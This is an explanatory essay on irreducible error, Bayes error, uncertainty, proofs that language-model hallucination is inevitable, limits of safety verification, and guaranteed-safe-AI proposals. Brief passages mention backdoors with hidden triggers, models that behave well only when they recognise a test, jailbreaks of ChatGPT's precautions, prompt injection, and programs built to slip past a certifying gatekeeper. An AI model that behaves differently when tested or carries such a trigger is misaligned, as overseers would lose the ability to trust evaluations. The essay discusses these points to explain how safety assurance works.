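# Irreducible error in AI systems and the demand for stronger safety guarantees

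## What irreducible error means and what counts as a guarantee

Every system that predicts, classifies or answers questions makes some mistakes. In statistics, irreducible error is the part that no predictor could avoid, however well built, if its inputs and task stay fixed and it has to answer every time. The idea is much older than modern AI, but it has become important in AI safety because developers, security agencies and researchers now often describe particular failures of AI systems as unavoidable. For example, *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) starts from the finding that nobody can fully prevent language models from giving wrong outputs, known as hallucinations.

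A developer may call a failure unavoidable in quite different situations. The inputs may lack information that the right answer depends on, so that even a perfect system would fail just as often. Current training methods may leave the failure in place when a better method would not. Or nobody may have tried very hard to fix it. The word "unavoidable" does not distinguish these cases, and a customer or regulator would want to respond differently to each.

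### The error that no predictor can remove

Suppose a model predicts a number, such as a pupil's average school grade, from a set of inputs *x*. Take all the pupils who share those inputs, and all the training samples that the developer might have drawn. The expected squared error then splits into three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat f(x))^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x]\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\hat f(x))}_{\text{variance}}$$

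Here *Y* is the true outcome and *f̂*(*x*) is the model's prediction. Noise is the spread of outcomes among pupils with the same *x*. Squared bias measures how far the model's average prediction lies from the true average for those pupils, for instance because the developer fitted a straight line to a curved relationship. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training sample to another. More data usually shrinks the variance and a richer model can shrink the bias, but the noise does not depend on the model.

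Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, call the noise term irreducible error and group bias and variance together as learning error. They studied a contest in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict American children's grades at age 15, using 2,121 training cases and 12,942 survey items per child from birth to age nine. The best entry scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 means guessing the average for everybody and 1 means perfect prediction.

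To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. One boy, whom they call Charles, had a grade average of 1.75 against a prediction of 3.15. That term he had been attending his online school from the basement, where he often played video games. No survey that ended at age nine could have recorded this. Other misses came from facts the survey could have covered but did not, or from answers it recorded too coarsely. Lundberg and colleagues count all of these as irreducible error, which falls only if the task changes. The score of 0.19 does not measure how much of the error is irreducible, because the remaining error combines noise with whatever the contestants failed to learn from 2,121 cases. Interviews can explain individual misses, but they do not show how much of the total error comes from each source.

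Classification has a floor of the same kind, which statisticians call the Bayes error. For a yes-or-no question, let η(*x*) be the probability that the right answer is yes, given the inputs. The best possible guess picks the likelier answer and is wrong with probability min(η, 1−η). The Bayes error is the average of this quantity over all cases:

$$\mathrm{Err}^{*}=\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\eta(x),\,1-\eta(x)\}\big]$$

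Each way of scoring mistakes has a lowest achievable expected loss, called the Bayes risk. Under squared error, the Bayes risk is the average of the noise term above (*Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification*, 2026).

The floor exists for any well-defined task, but people have to estimate it, and their estimates can be badly off. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes an example from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, here sorted into animals and everything else. Roughly 50 people had labelled each of 10,000 test pictures, and an earlier method used their disagreement to estimate the Bayes error. The estimate could not be right, because it was higher than the error rate of an existing image model, which got only 0.05% of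 the pictures wrong, or about five. Ushio and colleagues explain that the original labels in effect date from before the dataset's makers shrank the images, while the 50 annotators saw only the shrunken versions, so their disagreement reflected a harder task.

Calibration, which corrects the annotators' probabilities to match observed frequencies, helps but does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the error floor. Ushio and colleagues give the example of two equally common classes that can be told apart perfectly from the inputs. A method that assigns a probability of 50% to every case is perfectly calibrated, but it estimates an error floor of 50% when the true floor is zero. The reliability of an error floor quoted by a developer therefore depends on the method used to estimate it.

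### Chance and lack of knowledge

Machine learning researchers often draw the same distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin for dice, comes from chance in the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone may be equally unsure about both, but they can look the word up in a dictionary and have no comparable way to find out how the coin will land.

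Measuring more about each case can remove aleatoric uncertainty, even though it is usually called irreducible and only epistemic uncertainty is called reducible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when a system sees one feature of each case and separate cleanly when it sees two. Adding the second feature removes the aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because the system then needs more data to learn from. Similarly, *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that an observer who knew a coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance.

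More recent work disputes that the split is coherent. Kirchhof and colleagues return to the straight line fitted to curved data. Some researchers call the leftover error aleatoric, because no amount of data will remove it while the model remains a straight line. Others call it epistemic, because a more flexible model would remove it. A practitioner who labels an error aleatoric may stop looking for better models or better inputs. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments that estimated both quantities with a wide range of methods and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two, so in practice the estimates measured nearly the same thing.

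Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the standard definition and the standard measure conflict. The proof uses a hidden coin that has already landed. All the training data comes from site A, where labels are random flips unrelated to the hidden coin. The system has to predict a label at site B, where every label equals the hidden coin. A million more examples from site A would leave it at even odds, while one example from site B would settle the question. The uncertainty therefore does not come from chance, but more data of the same kind never reduces it.

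Young concludes that nobody can call an uncertainty reducible without saying which ways of collecting data are available. Real training sets are rarely so completely cut off from the cases of interest, but the result weakens only gradually. If one example in 100,000 comes from site B, the developer needs on the order of 100,000 examples to reduce the uncertainty much. If a failure persists as a dataset grows, the developer may therefore be collecting data in the wrong place.

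*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) suggests defining uncertainty in terms of a decision, as the lowest loss a decision-maker can expect given their present beliefs and available actions. Under this definition, uncertainty is the variance when the loss is squared error and the entropy when the loss is logarithmic. Two organisations with the same model and data can therefore face different amounts of uncertainty, because their mistakes have different consequences or because one has an option the other lacks.

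### A worked example

Consider a system that has to answer yes or no. In half of all cases the inputs settle the answer. In the other half the best available guess is right 80% of the time. The Bayes error is

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, or 10%.

No system that answers every case from these inputs can do better on average. If the developer's actual system is wrong 13% of the time, better training could reduce that by at most three percentage points.

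The system could also be allowed to abstain, which means declining to answer or handing the case to a person. If it abstains on the unsettled half, it makes no errors on the cases it answers, but someone else has to deal with the other half. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a handover as a loss of *c*, answering everything gives an average loss of 0.10 per case, and handing over the unsettled half gives 0.5*c*. Abstaining is therefore better whenever the loss from a handover is less than a fifth of the loss from a mistake. This assumes that the system can recognise the unsettled cases, which a real system has to learn to do and may learn badly.

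Adding a new input also works. If an extra measurement settles the difficult cases, the Bayes error falls to zero and the system still answers everything. If it only raises the accuracy of the best guess on those cases from 80% to 90%, the Bayes error falls to 5%. For a chatbot, the extra measurement may be a question to the user. Kirchhof and colleagues observe that the uncertainty in an ambiguous request seems irreducible only until the system can ask what the user meant.

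Changing the task has a similar effect. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, note that the size of the chance component differs between predicting when somebody will have a child and predicting whether they will. They insist that claims of irreducibility are "entirely conditional on information sets", and they criticize research that describes life outcomes as hard to predict without stating that condition. Lundberg and colleagues had tied their own definition to a fixed task, so the disagreement is partly about words, but it affects which errors count as irreducible. Lundberg and colleagues count the error from a survey answer recorded too coarsely as irreducible, while Yan and Rahal count it as reducible.

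Whether an error is irreducible thus always depends on the inputs, the task and whether the system must answer. Yan and Rahal add that nobody can ever know that all reducible error has gone, since nobody knows what people will be able to measure in future. That seems right for all the inputs that might one day exist, but for a fixed list of inputs, statisticians can estimate the lowest achievable error under stated assumptions. A developer's claim that a failure is unavoidable is incomplete until the developer names the inputs, the task and the reason the system must answer, so that others can check it.

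### Residual risk and three grades of assurance

An error rate does not by itself measure harm. Safety engineers use the term residual risk for the potential for harm that remains after risk-reduction measures. The entry on *residual risk* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, gives several similar definitions. The 2013 entry in Electropedia, the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, also distinguishes the risk left after the designer's protective measures from the risk left after the user's.

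Residual risk and irreducible error can change independently. If the system in the example recommends drug doses, its 10% error rate leaves a large residual risk when the doses go straight to patients and a much smaller one when a pharmacist checks each dose first. The system's Bayes error is the same either way. Residual risk can also be higher than necessary. When a known and affordable measure would have reduced it, the remainder is unaddressed risk. Some recent AI incidents suggest that such risk exists. According to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of safety research priorities, established methods such as fine-tuning, monitoring and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) could probably have prevented them.

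A guarantee is a statement that a property always holds, or holds with at least a stated probability, under listed assumptions. Irreducible error limits which guarantees are possible but doesn't rule out all of them. If the Bayes error is 10%, a developer might be able to guarantee an error rate of at most 12%, but nobody could guarantee at most 5% under the same assumptions. A guarantee about another property, such as that the system never issues a payment above a set limit, can hold regardless of the error rate.

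The strongest assurance is a worst-case proof. It needs a specification, which states precisely what property the system must satisfy, and a verifier, a procedure that proves or refutes that the system satisfies it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". Such a proof depends on the assumptions that the specification captures what people care about and that the mathematical model matches the real machine and its surroundings. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof of correctness, list their assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. They assume that about 340 lines of low-level code in the version for ARM processors are correct, that the hardware works as the model predicts, and that nobody has tampered with it.

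A probability bound is weaker than a proof because it only limits how often a system will violate its specification. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) accept both in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which proposes equipping AI systems with quantitative guarantees. A bound from testing assumes that the cases in use resemble the cases in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose long safe record might stop being informative if human drivers became more aggressive around such cars. Bounds that combine several components often also assume that the components fail independently. Two detectors that each miss one hazard in 1,000 will both miss only one in a million if their failures are independent, but as many as one in 1,000 if they fail on the same hazards.

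The third grade is an argued case, which engineers call a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It depends on its writers having found the hazards that matter and on the system in use still being the one they examined. Both conditions are harder to meet for AI than for aircraft or railways, because developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training and a supplier may update the model without the operator's control. An argued case can include proofs and bounds as evidence, but it is not itself a guarantee. Singapore AISI judges that quantitative methods cannot yet give strong assurance about how the most capable AI systems behave, so an argued case is the most attainable grade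 for those systems.

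## The view that some failures can never be removed

Some researchers hold that AI systems will always have certain failures, however much developers improve them, and that people should plan for these failures instead of waiting for a fix. The best-known support for this inherent-failure view is a set of mathematical proofs that apply to any language model that runs on a computer, whatever its design or training data.

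The Bayes error arises when the inputs do not determine the right answer. The proofs concern a different kind of error, in which the model gets some questions wrong even though each question determines which answers are right.

### The diagonal argument

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) ask whether any training procedure could produce a language model that never errs. Nobody has a formal definition of truth for ordinary language, so they work in a simplified world where a ground-truth function *f* assigns exactly one correct answer to every prompt. They define a language model as any program that, given a prompt, always stops and returns an answer. The model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, there is at least one prompt for which its answer differs from the one *f* assigns.

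The proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It has four steps:

1. List all possible prompts. Each prompt is a finite string of characters, so the list can start with the shortest strings and work upwards.
2. List the language models. A model changes as it trains, so each stage of each model's training gets its own place in the list.
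3. Draw a table with one row per model and one column per prompt, and enter every model's answer.
4. Build the ground truth one column at a time. The correct answer to prompt 0 can be anything except model 0's answer. The correct answer to prompt 1 can be anything except the answers of models 0 and 1. For prompt *i*, it has to differ from the answers of all models from 0 to *i*. Such an answer always exists, because the rule excludes only finitely many strings.

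Model *k* is then wrong on prompt *k* and on every later prompt. Every model has a place in the list, so every model is wrong on infinitely many prompts. The table below shows the start of a made-up example in which answers are numbers and the ground truth is the smallest number the rule allows.

| | Prompt 0 | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
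| Model 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Ground truth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Model 2 answers prompts 0 and 1 correctly, but the rule makes it wrong on prompt 2 and on everything after that.

The argument requires a list of models that a computer program could produce. A program can list all models whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the prompt's length, and Xu and colleagues note that this includes every existing language model. But no program can list all programs that always stop, so for computable models in general, Xu and colleagues prove only that each model has its own ground truth on which it errs infinitely often. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) later proved that there is a single ground truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. That ground truth cannot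 be computable, because a program that computed it would be a model that never errs on it.

In the original version the ground truth is computable, so some program answers every prompt correctly, but that program isn't on the list. The theorem therefore shows that every model on the list fails in some possible world, but not whether a given model fails in the actual one. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one. They also point out that some real questions have no computable answer, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running, and a general-purpose model may well receive such questions.

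Xu and colleagues conclude that a model cannot eliminate its own hallucinations. Asking it to reason step by step, having it check its own answers, or combining it with other models only produces another program to which the same theorem applies. The theorem may not apply to models that use databases, search engines or hand-written rules, because it assumes that the model learns only from examples of prompts and correct answers. A model that declines every question never hallucinates, but if it answers some questions that it did not see in training, the argument applies to those answers. Xu and colleagues therefore advise against letting language models make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside aids or human control.

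The experiments by Xu and colleagues are weaker evidence that failures are inevitable than their proof is. They asked five models, including a 2024 version of GPT-4, to list every string of a given length made from two letters. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so beyond some length no model with realistic running time could finish. But all five had failed by length seven, where the full answer is only 128 strings. All five also failed to identify the fifth character of a 256-character string, although Xu and colleagues prove that some model can learn this task perfectly. They infer that the models had not reached their theoretical limits, which means at least some of the observed failures were avoidable.

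### "We need to live with this"

In *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) argue that errors can enter at every stage of a language model's work. They argue that no training set contains every true fact, and no procedure can always retrieve the right fact or identify what the user meant. They also argue that a model cannot predict its own output before producing it, and that no fact-checker can correct every error in a finite number of steps. Most of their proofs rest on the halting problem and related problems. Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

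Banerjee and colleagues accept that better models may hallucinate less often, but they hold that the frequency can never reach zero. They still think language models can be very useful to people who know the risks and apply their own knowledge, and they recommend using the models to extend human thought, not replace it.

This advice is reasonable even if the proofs fail, and they do have gaps. A problem is undecidable when no single procedure gets every case right. Undecidability does not give any particular system a probability of failure, so it cannot establish that the frequency of failure stays above zero. Commercial chatbots also have a maximum answer length, so they always stop. To illustrate their claims, Banerjee and colleagues gave three chatbots an impossible instruction, which asked for text that would have to begin infinitely far back, and counted the replies as hallucinations.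 Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, also believes hallucination is inevitable, but notes that a model can respond to an impossible request by saying it cannot comply.

### Erring somewhere and erring often

The diagonal argument counts the prompts on which a model errs. People who use the model care more about how often it errs on the prompts they actually send. Suzuki and colleagues define the hallucination probability of a model *h* as

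$$\mathrm{HP}_{\mu}(h)=\Pr\big(h(S)\notin F_0(S)\big)$$

where *S* is a prompt drawn at random from the distribution μ of prompts in use, and *F*₀(*S*) is the set of acceptable answers to it. A prompt may have several acceptable answers, and one of them may be a statement that nobody can settle the question.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data, a suitable training method can make this probability arbitrarily small. Their result holds for every ground truth, including the one on which every computable model makes errors. The two theorems are compatible because an infinite set of prompts can have a tiny total probability.

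Suppose, for example, that users send prompt 0 half of the time, prompt 1 a quarter of the time, prompt 2 an eighth of the time, and so on, halving at each step. A model answers prompts 0 to 19 correctly and gets every later prompt wrong. It errs on infinitely many prompts, but the probability that a user sends one of them is

$$\frac{1}{2^{21}}+\frac{1}{2^{22}}+\frac{1}{2^{23}}+\dots=\frac{1}{2^{20}}\approx 0.00000095$$

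or about one in a million. If the model also learned the next ten prompts, the probability would fall to about one in a billion, and the set of prompts it gets wrong would still be infinite.

The training method in the proof memorizes every prompt and answer in the training data and returns an empty reply to anything else. Prompts beyond some length are so rare that they hardly matter. Only finitely many prompts are shorter than that, and a large enough sample will contain nearly all of the ones that users are likely to send. The Bayes error in this setting is zero, because every prompt has an acceptable answer that depends only on the prompt. There may be no computable model that reaches zero error, but models can get arbitrarily close to it.

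Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucination causes trouble in practice, the data or the algorithm is at fault, and the diagonal argument does not explain it. This seems right, since the argument gives no reason to expect a chatbot to get a well-documented date wrong. Nor does it justify a particular error rate, because it is compatible with any rate above zero. Adam Kalai and colleagues have separately proved lower bounds on how often certain models hallucinate.

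The first limit of this reply is the amount of data it requires. Using only 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ different strings of 20 characters, far more than anyone could collect. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about how language works, the data required by any training method grows exponentially with prompt length in the worst case. They think real models need less, because language has structure that a model can exploit, but they do not prove how much would be enough. The theorem therefore does not show that a developer with a 1% error rate could have achieved 0.01% with the data available.

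Some finite amount of data is enough, but to know in advance how much, the developer also needs to know something about the lengths of users' prompts. Every answer in the training data must be acceptable too, and the training prompts must come from the same distribution as the prompts in use. This last condition fails in Young's hidden coin example, where the system learns nothing about the right site from a million examples from the wrong one.

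The result also doesn't cover an adversary who chooses the inputs. In the numerical example, ordinary users hit an error about once in a million prompts, but an attacker who discovers that the model fails on prompt 20 can cause an error every time by sending that prompt. A low average error rate therefore offers little protection against attackers if even one bad input exists. For this reason, security agencies have warned that prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, may never have a complete fix.

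### Limits on proving that a system is safe

Several recent papers argue that verifiers, which a developer might use to catch the failures it cannot prevent, also have unavoidable gaps. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) bases its argument on how much information a case contains. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

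Hasan writes each case as a string *x* containing the system's input, its output and the policy that the output must follow. The verifier is a fixed formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. According to the theorem, once *n* is large enough, there is no specific *x* for which this verifier can prove both that *x* complies with the policy and that its complexity is above *n*.

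The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the verifier could prove such a statement for *n* = 1,000,000. A program could then go through all the proofs, stop at the first one of this form and print its *x*. The program needs a fixed part, say 1,000 bits, plus about 20 bits to store *n*. So about 1,020 bits are enough to print *x*, which contradicts the verifier's proof that printing *x* takes more than a million.

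Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given level of complexity. This goes further than the theorem, which only rules out proving compliance and high complexity together. For example, a policy might require a car's speed to stay below 50 km/h, with each case containing a long video recording and the speed the system chose. A verifier can check the speed and certify every compliant case, however complex the recording. It cannot prove that the recording is complex, but safety does not require that proof.

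*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a sounder argument for a similar conclusion. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has a finite rulebook and approves a program only if it finds a certificate of safety that a machine can check. The assistant could write a program that contains a copy of the rulebook and searches for a certificate of its own safety. The program performs a forbidden action if it finds one and otherwise keeps searching. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would find the certificate and perform the forbidden action. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies it, so the program searches forever and is safe. The rulebook has missed a safe program only slightly longer than the rulebook itself. Adding a rule for this program produces a new rulebook,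 which misses a different safe program.

If a program violates a simple prohibition, running it for long enough will expose the violation, but no amount of watching proves that a program will never commit one. For a rule against leaking a secret, the gatekeeper cannot reliably confirm either compliance or violation. It would have to compare what a program publishes under two different secrets, and when one run stops producing output, nobody may be able to tell whether it has finished or is just slow.

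Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that the problem is "adversarial rather than typical", and the paper does not claim that AI agents now in use fail. The gaps also disappear if the rule covers only a fixed number of steps, though any checker that is always correct must then take nearly that many steps on some programs.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Hasan, 2026) reaches a broader conclusion from Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The paper infers that nobody can decide whether a sufficiently general AI system is aligned. But the theorem only rules out a single procedure that works on all programs. A developer needs a proof for one program and can design that program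 to make the proof easier, as the developers of the seL4 kernel did. Hasan similarly recommends that each output come with a proof of compliance that a simple checker can confirm. Neither approach helps much when the developer trained the system for performance and has no proof to attach, as is usual with large language models.

### Open-ended tasks and a changing world

One practical argument for the inherent-failure view is that open-ended tasks have no complete specification. Like the other practical arguments, it does not depend on infinite lists. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) studies whether guardrails could reliably block undesirable requests to a language model, and observes that there is no universal definition of good and bad behaviour for such models. A careful parent and somebody planning to hurt people might both ask which cleaning products are dangerous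 to mix. A proof that a model always follows its written rules would not show that the rules handle this question well. The difficulty is real for a general-purpose chatbot but much smaller for a system with a narrow task, because its developers can often write down the most important requirements precisely.

Another argument is that the world changes. Bowen Xu agrees with Suzuki and colleagues that developers can largely remove hallucinations when future prompts resemble the training data, but denies that anyone can count on that resemblance. He cites Bertrand Russell's turkey, which was fed at the same time every day and expected to be fed again on the day it was slaughtered. Xu separates errors about facts in the training data, which developers can correct, from errors in generalizing to new cases, which they cannot rule out. A second model trained to detect errors would have the same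 problem, because it also has to generalize to new cases. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything new would avoid these errors, but it would function only as a database.

This is a good argument against a permanent guarantee of zero errors. It does not establish that errors will be frequent, and Bowen Xu grants that narrowing a system's scope and collecting more data improve its performance. The argument matters more when the environment changes fast and the developer is slow to notice. A system that reads printed postcodes faces less change than one that advises on current tax law.

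Supporters also worry about false confidence. If a company promises that its system never errs, users have little reason to check the answers, and any errors are more likely to cause harm. Xu and colleagues recommend that people treat language models as assistants and verify the output wherever precision is critical. Banerjee and colleagues likewise rely on users' common sense. Neither group measures how promises of perfection affect what users do, so the argument is plausible but lacks direct evidence.

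Telling people that failures are inevitable creates the opposite risk, that they will tolerate errors that better data or algorithms would remove. In a talk about the 2025 paper, Suzuki pointed to a *Nature* news article and a Wikipedia entry that assumed hallucination was inevitable, and urged developers to keep improving their data and algorithms. A developer could avoid both risks by publishing a measured error rate for a stated use. Users would then know how often to expect errors, and a competitor's lower rate would show that some were avoidable.

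## The view that developers should supply guarantees

A measured error rate describes how a system performed on the cases in a test. Supporters of the guarantee view think that anyone who builds a dangerous AI system should also supply a proof or a probability bound that covers the most serious harms. Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach "guaranteed safe AI". They propose building other components around the model so that its errors cannot lead to those harms, and they do not claim that developers can remove every error from the model itself.

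They argue that above some threshold of risk or capability, the developer should have to demonstrate that a system is safe, as the makers of aircraft and medical devices already do. They don't specify the threshold, but they expect tests alone to be insufficient once systems substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or begin to act autonomously. The developer would also have to list every assumption behind the guarantee, so that regulators and the public could challenge any they found unacceptable.

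### Why passing tests is not enough

Testing can find failures, but a clean result does not show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Someone with access to training could also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that is extremely hard to find without knowing what it is. A model that can recognise a test might behave well only during the test. More tests of the same kind do little to solve the last two problems, because they would still lack the trigger or be recognisable as tests.

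Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for understanding a system before relying on it, but engineers made bridges safer without formal proofs of the kind proposed for AI. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves recommend continuing with less demanding methods such as testing while researchers develop stronger ones.

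### World model, specification and verifier

Their proposal combines a specification, a verifier and a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. With the world model, the specification can limit those effects as well as the outputs. Other people can check the verifier's result, but it holds only if the world model is right.

Suppose, for example, that an AI controller manages a town's water tank. Every minute it decides how much water to pump in, and it tries to pump when electricity is cheap. Let *h* be the water level in metres, *u* the rise that the pump causes in one minute and *d* the fall caused by the town's demand. The world model is

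$$h_{t+1}=h_t+u_t-d_t,\qquad 0\le u_t\le 0.3,\qquad 0\le d_t\le 0.2$$

The specification is that the level always stays between 1 and 9 metres. The verifier does not know what the demand will be, so it approves a pump setting only if the level would stay within the limits at both extremes, when nobody draws any water and when demand is at its highest:

$$h_t+u_t\le 9\qquad\text{and}\qquad h_t+u_t-0.2\ge 1$$

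At a level of 1 metre, the verifier accepts any setting from 0.2 to 0.3, and at 9 metres it accepts only zero. It accepts at least one setting for every level in between. So if the level starts within its limits and the pump uses only accepted settings, the level stays within those limits forever.

This proof does not depend on how the controller works. The controller could be a neural network that nobody understands, with a large irreducible error in its demand forecasts. A bad forecast would waste electricity but could not empty the tank.

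Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible approaches to each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked, regardless of how hard they would be to build. The table shows some of the levels.

| | World model (0–5) | Specification (0–7) | Verifier (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0: no explicit model | 0: none | 0: no quantitative guarantee |
| Low | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by an AI model that nobody can inspect | 1–2: improvised or standard tests |
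| Middle | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 4–5: automated searches for inputs that cause failures |
| High | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| Highest | 5: no model, because the property holds in every possible world | 7: everything people might want, in every context | 10: the same bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

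A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, which can at least calculate how much of the possible situations it has not yet covered. The water tank has a level 3 specification and a level 10 verifier, and its world model reaches at least level 3 if water engineers have audited it.

The tank does well because it is simple. Dalrymple and colleagues list eight possible applications, and some of their specifications are still only goals in ordinary language, which no verifier could check in that form. The specification for household robots includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and the one for medical diagnosis requires precise diagnoses and effective treatment.

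### When the world model is wrong

Now suppose a pipe bursts and the tank loses 0.5 metres a minute. If the level was 1.1 metres, it falls to 0.9 within a minute even with the pump at full power. The proof is still correct, but it applies only when no pipe bursts. Critics of the guarantee view worry that the real world will always contain something the model leaves out, especially when the system deals with people, markets or ecosystems.

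One remedy is a more conservative model. If the engineers allow for losses of up to 0.5 metres a minute, the verifier finds no acceptable setting at a level of 1 metre, because the pump can add only 0.3 metres a minute. The failed proof reveals a real weakness, which the water company can fix by buying a bigger pump before a pipe bursts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in a similar way. The world model would list everything a person might do, instead of predicting what they will do, and the system would have to be safe in every case. This can be very restrictive, since a self-driving car that had to allow for every possible movement of every pedestrian might never be able to leave its parking space.

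The guarantee can also include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε in each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for *n* steps with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

For a tank whose model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each minute, this gives 99.86% for one day but only about 59% for a year. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest that operators could approve a system for a limited period and verify it again before it ends. This helps only if the new check shows whether the model still holds. The engineers also have to estimate ε, and they may have little data on events as rare as a burst main.

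A further safeguard is a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup system when they disagree. In the tank, any fall of more than 0.2 metres in a minute would show that the model was wrong, and the backup could close the outlet valve. How much this helps depends on the margin. With the pump at full power, a burst would take 20 minutes to lower the level from 5 metres to 1, but only half a minute to lower it from 1.1 metres to 1.

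Dalrymple and colleagues make two more general replies. They note that any method for making AI safe relies on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is an advantage over an informal judgement that a system seems safe, although an explicit belief can still be false. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because the system's knowledge might exist only in a form that no human could audit, and a system can also do serious damage by accident, without understanding its surroundings.

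### When nobody can write the specification

A developer can specify a water level in one line, but nobody knows how to write a specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, as the earlier question about mixing cleaning products illustrates. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful. Verifying this would require a reliable way to read the model's beliefs, which is difficult when nobody understands how the model works.

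A measurable substitute for harm may track it well in ordinary conditions but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Developers could try to learn a specification from data about people's preferences, but even unlimited data usually fits several different sets of preferences, and the learned specification is typically as hard to inspect as the model it is supposed to control.

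Dalrymple and colleagues respond mainly by narrowing the task. A specification may forbid more than it needs to, as long as everything it allows is safe. It can also apply to a whole system when nobody can write one for a component. For instance, engineers can formally define what it means for a car to avoid a collision, even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in a photograph. Other near-term targets include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

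These goals are useful, but none of them guarantees that a general-purpose chatbot won't give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the system should aim for. However, a rough training target can still improve a model's average behaviour, while a guarantee based on a rough specification may fail in the cases it was supposed to cover.

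### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme's goals in early 2024 were to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks its outputs.

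ARIA has since moved away from that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled a competition for teams to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who has succeeded him as director, reports in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million went instead to tools for writing and checking formal models. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

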